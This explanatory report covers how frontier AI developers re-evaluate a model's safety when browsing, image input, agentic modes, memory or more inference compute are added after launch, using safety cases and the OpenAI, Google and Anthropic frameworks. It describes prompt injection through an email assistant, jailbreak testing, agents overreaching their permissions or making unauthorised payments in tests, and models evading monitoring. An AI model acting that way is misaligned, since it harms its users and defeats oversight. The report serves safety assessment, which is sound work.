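# Re-evaluating an AI model's safety when new capabilities are added after launch

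## What is checked before launch, and what is added afterwards

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text, images and other data. Before releasing a model, the leading developers test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and use the results to decide who can have access to it and with what safeguards. The product keeps changing after release. A chatbot that handled only text at launch may, a few months later, accept photographs, search the web, read its user's email and work alone for hours on a task.

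A post-launch change is anything that alters what a released model can do or access, with or without new training. Many are harmless, but others invalidate one of the developer's reasons for judging the model safe, and the purpose of re-evaluation is to identify these.

### Testing before release

Developers start with capability evaluations, each of which tests whether a model can do one specified thing, dangerous or useful. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks that required it to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from beginning to end. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. These scores appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a company's report on the safety testing of a model or product.

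Such scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. A model that refuses half the questions looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version without the usual training to refuse. The experts who probed the model by hand generally had web search and research tools switched on, so a capability result already depends on which tools the model was given.

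In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model tends to cause harm, alongside tests of what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a recent example set in imitation workplaces with email, messaging, a browser and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

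Developers also attack their own safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harm, including training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting access. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals. OpenAI uses automated attackers that adjust their approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it provides no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. These tests leave out the finished product's filters, so they measure one layer of protection and provide little evidence about the others.

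### From results to a decision

To make a decision, a company compares test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which its own rules or a law require stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the upper one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, so it applies real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the upper threshold, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

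A model's safety margin is the distance between its measured ability and the next threshold. For Mythos 5.1, that margin consists largely of weaknesses that testers observed under particular conditions. A tool added after launch that made up for one of these weaknesses would narrow the margin.

OpenAI also describes Astra's abilities as dependent on tools and access. Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can discover previously unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them, in a wide range of well-defended systems and without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI strengthened its protections before release for this reason.

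The launch decision usually falls between full release and no release. In April 2026, after a sharp rise in test scores, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers at first.

Each of these decisions rests on a launch safety case, which is the argument, written out or not, that the model is safe enough to release in this form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If the use or the setting changes, the argument may no longer apply, even if every test result in it is still correct. Companies publish parts of the launch safety case in the system card, and those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice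 for general-purpose AI also give the EU's AI Office a safety report, called the Model Report.

### What can change

A developer may change a released model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised body of data. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies often let customers do this too, which can widen the range of dangerous abilities a developer has to consider. The need for new tests is clear in this case, because the earlier tests were run on weights that the product no longer uses.

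The software and tools around a model can change while its weights stay the same. Much of what users experience as "the model" is a scaffold, software that feeds the model steps, tools and its own earlier output. The scaffold usually supplies the model's affordances, the things it has the means to do, such as browsing, running code or sending email. Written instructions alone can also change what a model does. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, with no retraining. Scaffolds also affect measured ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that the simple scaffold in one of its cybersecurity test suites lowers success rates, so the results understate what models can do with a better one.

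Who uses the model, and for what, can also change after launch. Anthropic sells identical weights under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos relaxes some of those filters for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 and had recently expanded the vetting programmes, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Admitting more organisations changes the user population on which the original safety judgement was based, even though the weights stay the same and the software may too.

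A single product launch can combine these. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, takes on recurring work, and follows up by text message, email and Slack.

### How risk changes while the weights stay the same

When a model gains image input, a user can put the harmful part of a request in a picture and the rest in text. A model that reliably refuses the written version may not recognise the combination, so OpenAI tests image input separately with disallowed requests that mix text and images. New types of output raise a similar problem, since a text filter does not by itself check speech or edited photographs.

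Tools make a model more capable. Anderljung and colleagues compared the model to a carpenter, whose capabilities vary with the tools she has, and noted that a model with a calculator, a search engine and a few examples of their use performs much better than one without them. Tools also expose the model to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them against its user's interest. In the standard example, given in the 2023 paper, an email assistant opens a message that looks harmless to its owner but contains an instruction to send the owner's data elsewhere.

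In an agentic mode, the model takes many actions towards a goal with little human direction, which creates a risk that circumstances will change before it finishes. For example, a user may withdraw a permission during a task, and an agent that does not detect the change will continue without authority. In an ordinary chat, the user would usually see the next step before it had any effect.

The context window is the amount of text or other input that a model can take into account at once. Lengthening it allows longer conversations, and some faults appear only late in a conversation. So OpenAI's mental health tests use simulated users who keep talking, and examiners count every reply that breaks policy instead of judging only the last one. If a developer tested a model only on short conversations and then lengthened the window, the model's behavior late in long conversations would be untested.

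Memory carries information between sessions and tasks, sometimes to where it does not belong. OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks in one persistent environment and changed what they were authorised to do from task to task. The agents sometimes took information from one task into an unrelated one. Increasing the number of intervening tasks from five to ten raised the share of samples with a flagged overreach from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate, meaning a reasonable user might not strongly object to them, and found no severe ones.

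An increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce an answer, is the least visible of these changes, because a company can make it by altering a setting. Testers usually count inference compute in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect on a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model on cybersecurity tasks, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with a limit of 50 million.

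Extra inference compute improves scores on only some tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size on the five in their main experiment. Scores in advanced mathematics and computer-terminal tasks kept rising well past the usual limit, while on a medical benchmark every model levelled off within it. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on ability, and treating it as a ceiling weakens the argument for launch. Companies have been slow to reflect this in their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's published framework 25% for how it explains the treatment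 of post-training enhancements in its assessments, and asked for more detail on inference compute in particular.

### More ability, or less cover

These examples involve two effects. The first is that the model can do more than it could at launch, which shrinks the safety margin. The assessor then has to run capability evaluations with the new feature switched on to find out whether the model has crossed a threshold. The second is that the existing safeguards cover less of what the model does, even though it can do no more than before. This happens when the filter does not read images, or when the refusal training never included an instruction hidden in a calendar entry. Repeating the capability evaluations would not detect this problem, so the assessor needs to rerun the safeguard tests through the new feature.

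Giving a model more inference compute mainly makes it more capable, while adding image input often means that existing safety measures cover less of what it receives. Web access commonly does both, because a model that can look up facts online is also exposed to whatever a page's author has written.

OpenAI mainly considered whether its existing safety work covered dots, the new scaffold. For dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, the appendix on dots refers back to the results for Astra. For safeguards, OpenAI compared the model's results in dots with those in Codex, its existing coding product. The filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack testing in both, and 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots against 85% in Codex. This is good evidence that the filters work about as well in dots as in Codex.

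The question of ability is less settled, because dots have a new setting that guides how long they work, and AISI's results suggest that longer runs sometimes achieve more. This may make little difference in cybersecurity, where OpenAI already treats Astra as Critical. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High, one level below Critical, so an assessor would want to know whether the original tests allowed as much working time as a dot can have.

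### The proposals of 2023

Researchers described the problem before most of these features existed. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, gave two reasons to keep evaluating models after release. Users would find unanticipated applications and prompts, and developers would update their models, whether by fine-tuning or by "expanding the model's access to external tools". They wrote that any update that could increase risk should be evaluated before launch, and that a large one could go through the entire pre-release process again. They also wanted evaluators to study models with and without tools and filters.

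Their suggestions for judging the size of a change are less useful now. They proposed measuring the additional training as a percentage of the original, and looking at improvement on key benchmarks. Giving a model access to email may involve no training, so the first measure would be zero, and a benchmark would show the change only if testers ran it with the mailbox connected.

Two months later, in a paper on regulation, Anderljung and an overlapping group of colleagues recommended a lightweight repeat of the risk assessment at regular intervals, such as every three months, and another before any large update. They reasoned that a model's usable ability can rise without any action by its developer. For example, GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. The paper also said that developers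 should keep the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice, and should promptly change the restrictions on it if a repeat assessment placed it at a different level of risk.

The paper proposed three triggers for re-evaluating a model's safety: the passage of time, a large update, and significant new information, found after release, about the model's capabilities or risks. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 97% agreed that AI laboratories should continually evaluate models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. This is harder in practice, because a quarterly check would have come too late for dots, which followed Astra in under four weeks, and users' discoveries about a new feature come only after its launch. Whether such a feature is re-evaluated before launch therefore depends largely on what counts as a large update, and the paper acknowledges in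 a footnote that the term still needed a more precise definition.

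## Writing down what the launch safety case depends on

Even a small change to a released model can undermine one of the reasons for releasing it. An assessor can therefore list what the launch safety case depended on and check each change against that list, rather than judging updates by their size. This works only if the safety case states the evidence and assumptions behind every conclusion.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

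Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI safety case four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope describes the system and its release, including who has access and which safeguards operate, and lists the conditions under which the case holds. The scope is the most useful component for re-evaluation, because a post-launch change usually departs from something written there.

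Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to connect an objective to a test result. Their top claim, that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to prove directly, so they argue from it to more specific claims until they reach ones that a test can support. Some arguments use decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, such as one for each combination of attacker, method and target. Others use substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, if a model fails a set of test exercises in finding security flaws, the developer concludes that it is also poor at finding them in real software.

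Each step depends on a side-claim. Decomposition is valid only if the list of parts is complete, and substitution only if the exercises and test conditions represent real use. Post-launch changes tend to make these side-claims false. Suppose a model without tools scores below a cybersecurity apprentice, and the developer then gives it a browser. The score is still correct, but it is weak evidence about real attacks because the test conditions no longer match the product. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

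### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies safety arguments by the reason for expecting no catastrophe. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To support it, testers first identify strategies that a user or the model itself might use to cause the harm. They then design proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do, and show that the model fails them even after training on examples.

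Tools, better scaffolds, more inference compute and fine-tuning can all invalidate an inability argument, because each can make a model more capable. Training the model on examples before testing it only partly protects against this. Clymer and colleagues note that if the model still fails after such training, the failure is strong evidence only about the strategies in the examples, and a new tool may make a different strategy possible. Weakening a filter does not affect an inability argument, because the argument does not rely on the filter.

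A control argument is the claim that safeguards prevent the model from causing harm that it could cause if unrestricted. Testers assume that some users and some copies of the model will try the best strategy available to them, then check whether the safeguards stop it. New inputs and outputs can invalidate this argument by creating a way to cause harm that no safeguard covers. Changing who has access or relaxing a filter can also invalidate it, as can a gain in ability, since a more capable model may get past monitoring that used to be sufficient.

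A developer that relies on trustworthiness argues that the model could cause the harm but consistently avoids doing so. The evidence comes from observing the model in many situations, so the argument weakens when a change creates situations unlike those in the tests. Agentic modes, memory and longer context all create such situations, and fine-tuning can alter the behaviour itself. Clymer and colleagues also warn of rare inputs that cause severe misbehaviour and that testers may never try. An agent that runs continuously takes in far more material than a chatbot, so it is more likely to encounter one of these inputs.

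Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first, then control, then trustworthiness. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers mostly relied on inability, but that is no longer true in the most dangerous areas. OpenAI now relies on safeguards for Astra in cybersecurity, and Anthropic does for Mythos 5.1 in biology. A change to a filter or to a list of approved customers can therefore undermine a launch case, which it could not do when the case relied on inability.

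### A worked example

Assessors rarely receive a safety case in this form. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. An outside assessor therefore usually has to reconstruct the claims from a system card.

A developer launches a hypothetical Model M as a text-only chatbot with no tools and a 32,000-token context window. The launch safety case contains five claims. The cyber claim follows the template by Goemans and colleagues, which addresses the risk that a model lets an attacker perform like someone from a more skilled group.

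| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Observation that would show the assumption false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** (inability): M cannot raise a technical novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Users cannot get more out of M than the testers did | M scored below apprentices at finding and exploiting flaws | M passes the same exercises with a tool, a better scaffold or more tokens |
| **Biology** (control): a filter on messages and replies stops users getting help to make a pathogen | Everything that passes between user and M is text | Testers could not get past the filter | Part of a harmful exchange never reached the filter |
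| **Action** (control): nothing M produces has any effect until a person acts on it | M's only output is text on the user's screen | Design documents, and a check that M has no network access | M's output reaches another computer before the user has read it |
| **Instructions** (trustworthiness): M does what its user wants, within the developer's rules | Only the user and the developer write what M reads, and no task outlasts the context window | Behaviour tests in conversations of up to 32,000 tokens | M receives a third party's text, or continues a task beyond 32,000 tokens |
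| **Weights** (a condition of the other four): outsiders cannot copy or retrain M | Only a few staff accounts can reach the servers that hold the weights | A security audit | M, or a program it runs, can connect to those servers |

The developer then adds browsing, which runs on separate computers, then image input, then an agentic mode in which M runs code and sends email for hours. In the next table, a claim "fails" if the change contradicts it or removes a safeguard it needs. It is "unknown" if the launch evidence no longer covers the product, although the claim may still be true. It "survives" if the change doesn't affect it.

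| Claim | Browsing | Image input | Agentic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Unknown: M can look up known flaws and methods | Unknown: M can read screenshots and diagrams | Unknown: M can try an attack, read the error and try again |
| **Biology** | Unknown: a harmless-looking reply can link to a harmful page | Fails: the filter cannot read a request in a picture | Fails: the filter does not check M's files and emails |
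| **Action** | Fails: opening a page sends data to another computer | Survives | Fails: M acts before anyone reads its output |
| **Instructions** | Unknown: strangers write web pages | Unknown: a photograph can contain a stranger's text | Unknown: the tests covered conversations, not long tasks |
| **Weights** | Survives | Survives | Unknown until someone checks what M's code can reach |

The agentic mode alone puts all five claims in doubt. If a claim is marked "unknown", the developer needs to test it, for example by repeating the cyber exercises with the browser switched on. If a claim fails, the developer needs a new safeguard or a different argument, because repeating the old test won't help. For example, the developer could replace the action claim with a rule that M must ask for approval before it sends anything. It would then need evidence that M obeys the rule and that users read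 the requests before approving them.

A claim can fail without leading to harm. After image input is added, the filter still reads M's replies and may catch most of the dangerous ones. But testers measured the filter when it could read both the user's messages and M's replies, so their result does not show how well it works on replies alone.

Features also interact. Once M has both browsing and image input, it can take in images that no user uploaded, such as a picture on a web page. Testing the two features separately would miss this. Clymer and colleagues assess interactions between parts of a system in a separate step of their risk assessment for a similar reason.

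### Keeping the case up to date

Goemans and colleagues' template makes some provision for later change. Nobody can test for kinds of cyberattack that do not exist yet, so the developer has to show that it monitors both the use of its model and the wider threat. It also needs a written protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and evidence that it would respond effectively to a new risk.

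*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes supporting this work with software. It combines two methods from the self-driving car industry. Safety performance indicators are measurements tied to particular claims, and a measurement that crosses its threshold counts as evidence against its claim. Checkable safety arguments connect the claims to data about the system, so software can detect when the two no longer agree. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the cyber template.

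For Model M, the developer would begin before launch by attaching an indicator to each claim, such as M's score on the cyber exercises, with the apprentices' score as the threshold. It would also store the scope (text only, no tools, 32,000 tokens) as data and connect each item to the claims that depend on it. When an engineer switched on browsing, the software would detect that "no tools" was no longer true and follow the connections to the cyber, biology, action and instructions claims. Staff would then run new tests, rewrite the affected parts and send the revised case to whoever decides whether the product stays available.

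The revision is only semi-automated, because software can detect a mismatch or a crossed threshold but people still have to judge whether the argument is convincing. The software also depends on what people thought to record. If nobody had noted that M's biology filter needs text, the software would not flag the addition of image input. Indicators based on real use change only after the product is in use, and Cârlan and colleagues accept that for the most severe risks the first version of the argument still has to be right.

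### Allowing for improvements after launch

An inability argument has to hold for as long as the model is in use, but methods for drawing more capability out of models keep improving. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers are unlikely to discover the best possible scaffold for a task. A developer can argue that future scaffolds will add too little to matter, or it can track their progress and reassess the model. Clymer and colleagues would also approve a system only for a fixed period, with a new assessment before any extension.

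Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose safety case includes a buffer for later improvements to the model. The buffer covers a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus an allowance for further training based on 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. Once the model exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires companies to say when their justification would no longer hold.

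Researchers have not settled how large such a buffer should be or how to tell when a model has exceeded it. The part for training is easy to check because a developer knows how much computing power it has used. The part for scaffolding depends on a forecast, and gains do not arrive evenly over a year. AISI's tests of inference compute showed that a developer could use up a year's allowance by changing one setting. It is also not obvious how much of the buffer a new tool uses until someone measures what the tool adds to the model's ability and compares the result with the safety margin.

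Developers that publish a model's weights need a larger buffer, because they cannot take the model back. Goemans and colleagues say such a release may need more foresight for this reason. The buffer would have to cover any tool or training that users might add later.

### Criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries without much of the method that made it useful. In those industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to deploy, and the model counts as safe because the developer's tests found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with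 test flights as one step among many.

They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent, asking whether a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Another objection is that the cyber template bases its claim that new kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. This is a serious gap for re-evaluation because the evidence consists of the monitoring and the revision protocol, and without an argument an assessor cannot tell how much monitoring would be enough.

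Feakins and colleagues recommend established practices such as keeping a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it, and naming a person to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Their example covers weapons of mass destruction and models that deceive their developers, and lists controls for development, deployment and afterwards.

The earlier papers give a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case holds and to withdraw approval if it does not. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a case covering every risk over a system's whole life is not yet feasible, and offer their template as a building block. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work mentions the later stages, but think it does so in too little depth.

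Anyone who re-evaluates a model needs to know how it was developed. Suppose a model fails a biology test. If the safety case includes only the failure, an assessor cannot predict which changes would reverse it. If the safety case also includes the fact that the developer removed material on pathogens from the training data, the assessor can see that browsing might supply the missing information.

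In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects that companies under pressure to keep going would produce confusing and disputed safety cases, get them approved and release dangerous models anyway. This is a strong reason not to treat an approved safety case as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason not to list the case's assumptions, because an assessor can still show that browsing has removed a reason for releasing Model M, even if the original reasons were never conclusive.

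OpenAI had conceded part of the difficulty two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. It still says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This would move the safety case into development, as Feakins and colleagues had urged.

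According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the guidelines also require a member of another team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

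A similar rule for products would require a company to suspend a feature if one of the launch assumptions behind it turned out to be false. However, OpenAI's guidelines are about training, and adding a tool to a finished model may not require any training. OpenAI launched dots, which run on the already released Astra, the day after it published the guidelines.

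## Deciding whether to re-evaluate: the companies' own rules

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that describe how they test models for severe risks and what protection they require for dangerous models. Each framework contains a re-evaluation trigger, a condition that requires the company to assess a model's safety again. The exact wording matters because the company decides whether a new feature meets the condition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use different triggers, so giving a model a browser might require a new assessment at one company but not at another.

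### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of ability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

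OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on the test results for each model the framework covers. If a model needs safeguards, OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards and gives evidence that they work. Together, the reports serve much the same purpose as a launch safety case.

A new or updated deployment has to go through this process if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and carries a risk that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI's examples include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding "significant new features".

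This rule suits post-launch changes well because it applies even if the weights stay the same, and it covers both ways a new feature can undermine a launch decision. The feature can make the model more capable, which puts the Capabilities Report out of date, or it can open a gap in the safeguards, which puts the Safeguards Report out of date. An assessor can go through both reports and mark the statements that the feature contradicts.

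Some of those statements depend on what the model can reach. For example, OpenAI says it might rely on the claim that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks the output channels or permissions to do so. If the company relied on that claim at launch and then connected the model to email, it would need a different claim. If it had also claimed that the people with access would not misuse the model, it would have to reconsider that before opening a restricted model to more customers.

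OpenAI's thresholds refer to tools. In cybersecurity, the definition of Critical includes what a model can do with them. In biology, a model can reach Critical if someone could connect it to equipment and have it complete the production of a biological threat on its own. OpenAI therefore cannot dismiss a new tool just because the underlying model has not changed. Since the biology definition covers what the model could do if connected, the first tests should already have considered tools beyond those in the launch product.

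The framework's main limit is its definition of severe harm. Suppose a prompt injection causes an assistant to send its user's private emails to a stranger. The user may suffer badly, but the harm is far below the framework's threshold, so the framework alone would not require new tests for that risk. OpenAI does test for prompt injection in its wider safety work. An assessor who finds no Preparedness assessment of a new email feature therefore cannot conclude that OpenAI broke its rules or that the feature is safe for users.

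### Tests that anticipate later features

A company can reasonably skip new capability evaluations if the original ones already included the feature. OpenAI tests its models with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the testers gave the model a good browser before launch, adding a similar browser for customers should not reveal much new ability.

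An assessor should ask which tools the testers used, how long they let the model work and when they ran the tests. OpenAI accepts that methods keep improving and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. It says it monitors these improvements and reassesses its evaluations as needed. A browser test from the spring may therefore be weak evidence about a much better browsing agent in the autumn.

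Thoroughly testing a model's abilities also provides no evidence about its safeguards. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and thinks most deployments will need few new ones. Reuse saves work when the old and new products handle text the same way, but it is risky when a feature brings in material that a filter cannot read. OpenAI's comparison of blocked requests in dots and Codex was one way to check whether reused safeguards still work.

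OpenAI makes a similar allowance for models that it creates by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling an existing one (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). If the original model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its ability has risen significantly. The company will find such a reason only if someone runs at least a few tests.

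### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under laws in California and the EU. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

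For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and cases where the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A serious incident could also require an update.

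The example about integrations is the part of OpenAI's rules that best fits a chatbot gaining access to a mailbox. It depends on risk rather than ability, so it would apply to a feature that exposes the model to hostile messages without making it more capable, provided the possible harm is large enough. OpenAI assesses the risk before updating the report, but it does not promise to finish the assessment before customers receive the feature.

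For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the Model Report needs updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities weakens this check. If OpenAI added image input that its filter could not read, the model might score the same on every capability evaluation, and the six-monthly check could end without an update. The separate rule about undermined assumptions would still apply, but only if somebody noticed the gap. The exemption for an approaching release makes sense only if customers switch quickly to the new model, because the old one may otherwise stay in use with its new features.

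OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Such tests could be used to check a new feature without a full assessment. But OpenAI does not commit to running them, so an outsider cannot treat a missing test as a broken promise.

### Google's two-part test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear earlier. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

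Under Google's rules, a later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes this increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

The part about justification resembles checking each change against the launch safety case. A large improvement in poetry would not require new biology tests, because the decision that the model was safe did not depend on it being bad at poetry. But the part about capability excludes changes that only weaken the safeguards. If Google relaxed a filter, the model's ability would stay the same, so the test would not be met even if the launch decision had depended heavily on that filter.

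Google deals with safeguards separately. Once a model has reached a capability level, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment. After deployment, Google may update its assessment based on monitoring and incidents, and it sends material changes to a safety case back to the same body. A new feature is therefore reviewed before launch if Google treats the launch as a new deployment, but otherwise the review may have to wait for evidence from customers' use.

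The timing of the capability check creates another gap. Google compares versions when it completes a round of post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Staff consider the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and may repeat a light set of the tests for dangerous abilities. Connecting an unchanged model to a mailbox involves no post-training, so it would not trigger this routine check. Google says it manages risk before and after deployment "as appropriate", which permits a check in this case but does not require one.

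Google's method has two strengths that partly compensate. Google aims to include in its original tests the scaffolds, inference compute and other aids that people are likely to use with the model. It also compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. If it compared each version only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without prompting a test.

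Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to get a warning before a model reaches them. The gap must be wide enough that a model won't cross it before the next full assessment. If progress is faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. This works best when capability rises gradually. A new tool can raise it all at once on the day of its release, and the gap then helps only if Google has tested the model with that tool.

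### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used fixed triggers for a new assessment. Version 3.4, from July 2026, relies instead on periodic Risk Reports and on whether a model is "significantly more capable".

Periodic reports have an advantage for features added after launch, because they give the company a regular occasion to review its current products without anyone having to decide that a particular update was important. The disadvantage is that a feature released just after one report could be in use for months before the next.

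The capability test could bring the assessment forward, but its wording fits a new model better than a new feature. A coding agent might make an existing model significantly more capable, in which case the test should arguably apply. The wording is much harder to apply to a change in the safeguards or in which customers have access, such as admitting more organisations to Claude Mythos.

### The three rules applied to Model M

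The table shows how each company's trigger would probably apply to the three features added to the hypothetical chatbot Model M if that company had launched it.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browsing** | Yes, if M with a browser could plausibly reach High in cybersecurity | Unclear: M may have had no new training | Only if browsing makes M significantly more capable |
| **Image input** | Yes: the Safeguards Report assumed that the filter could read everything | Probably: Google considers types of input when it compares versions | Probably not: the main problem is the filter |
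| **Agentic mode** | Yes: it affects both ability and safeguards | Probably, if Google treats it as a new version of M | Probably: M can do much more |
| **Who decides** | The Safety Advisory Group if it is unclear whether the rules apply; company leaders on release | Google's governance body on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Anthropic |
| **On what evidence** | The launch reports, then new test results | M's origin, size, inputs and benchmark scores, and sometimes light tests for dangerous abilities | A comparison of M's ability with and without the feature |
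| **Before or after release** | Before | Before, if the test is met; otherwise after, through monitoring | At the next Risk Report, unless the capability test is met |

OpenAI's trigger covers the most cases here because it refers to deployment conditions. But staff still have to predict whether Model M could plausibly reach a threshold with a browser before they have run the tests that would show whether it does. When they are uncertain, it is sensible to run the inexpensive automated tests, since a wrong guess could lead them to release a dangerous capability.

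The image example is the hardest for a rule about ability, because adding image input weakens the biology filter but may not make Model M any better at biology. The change would probably get attention at Google, because adding image input usually involves training and gives the model a new type of input. Someone who reads "capability" more strictly could dispute even that.

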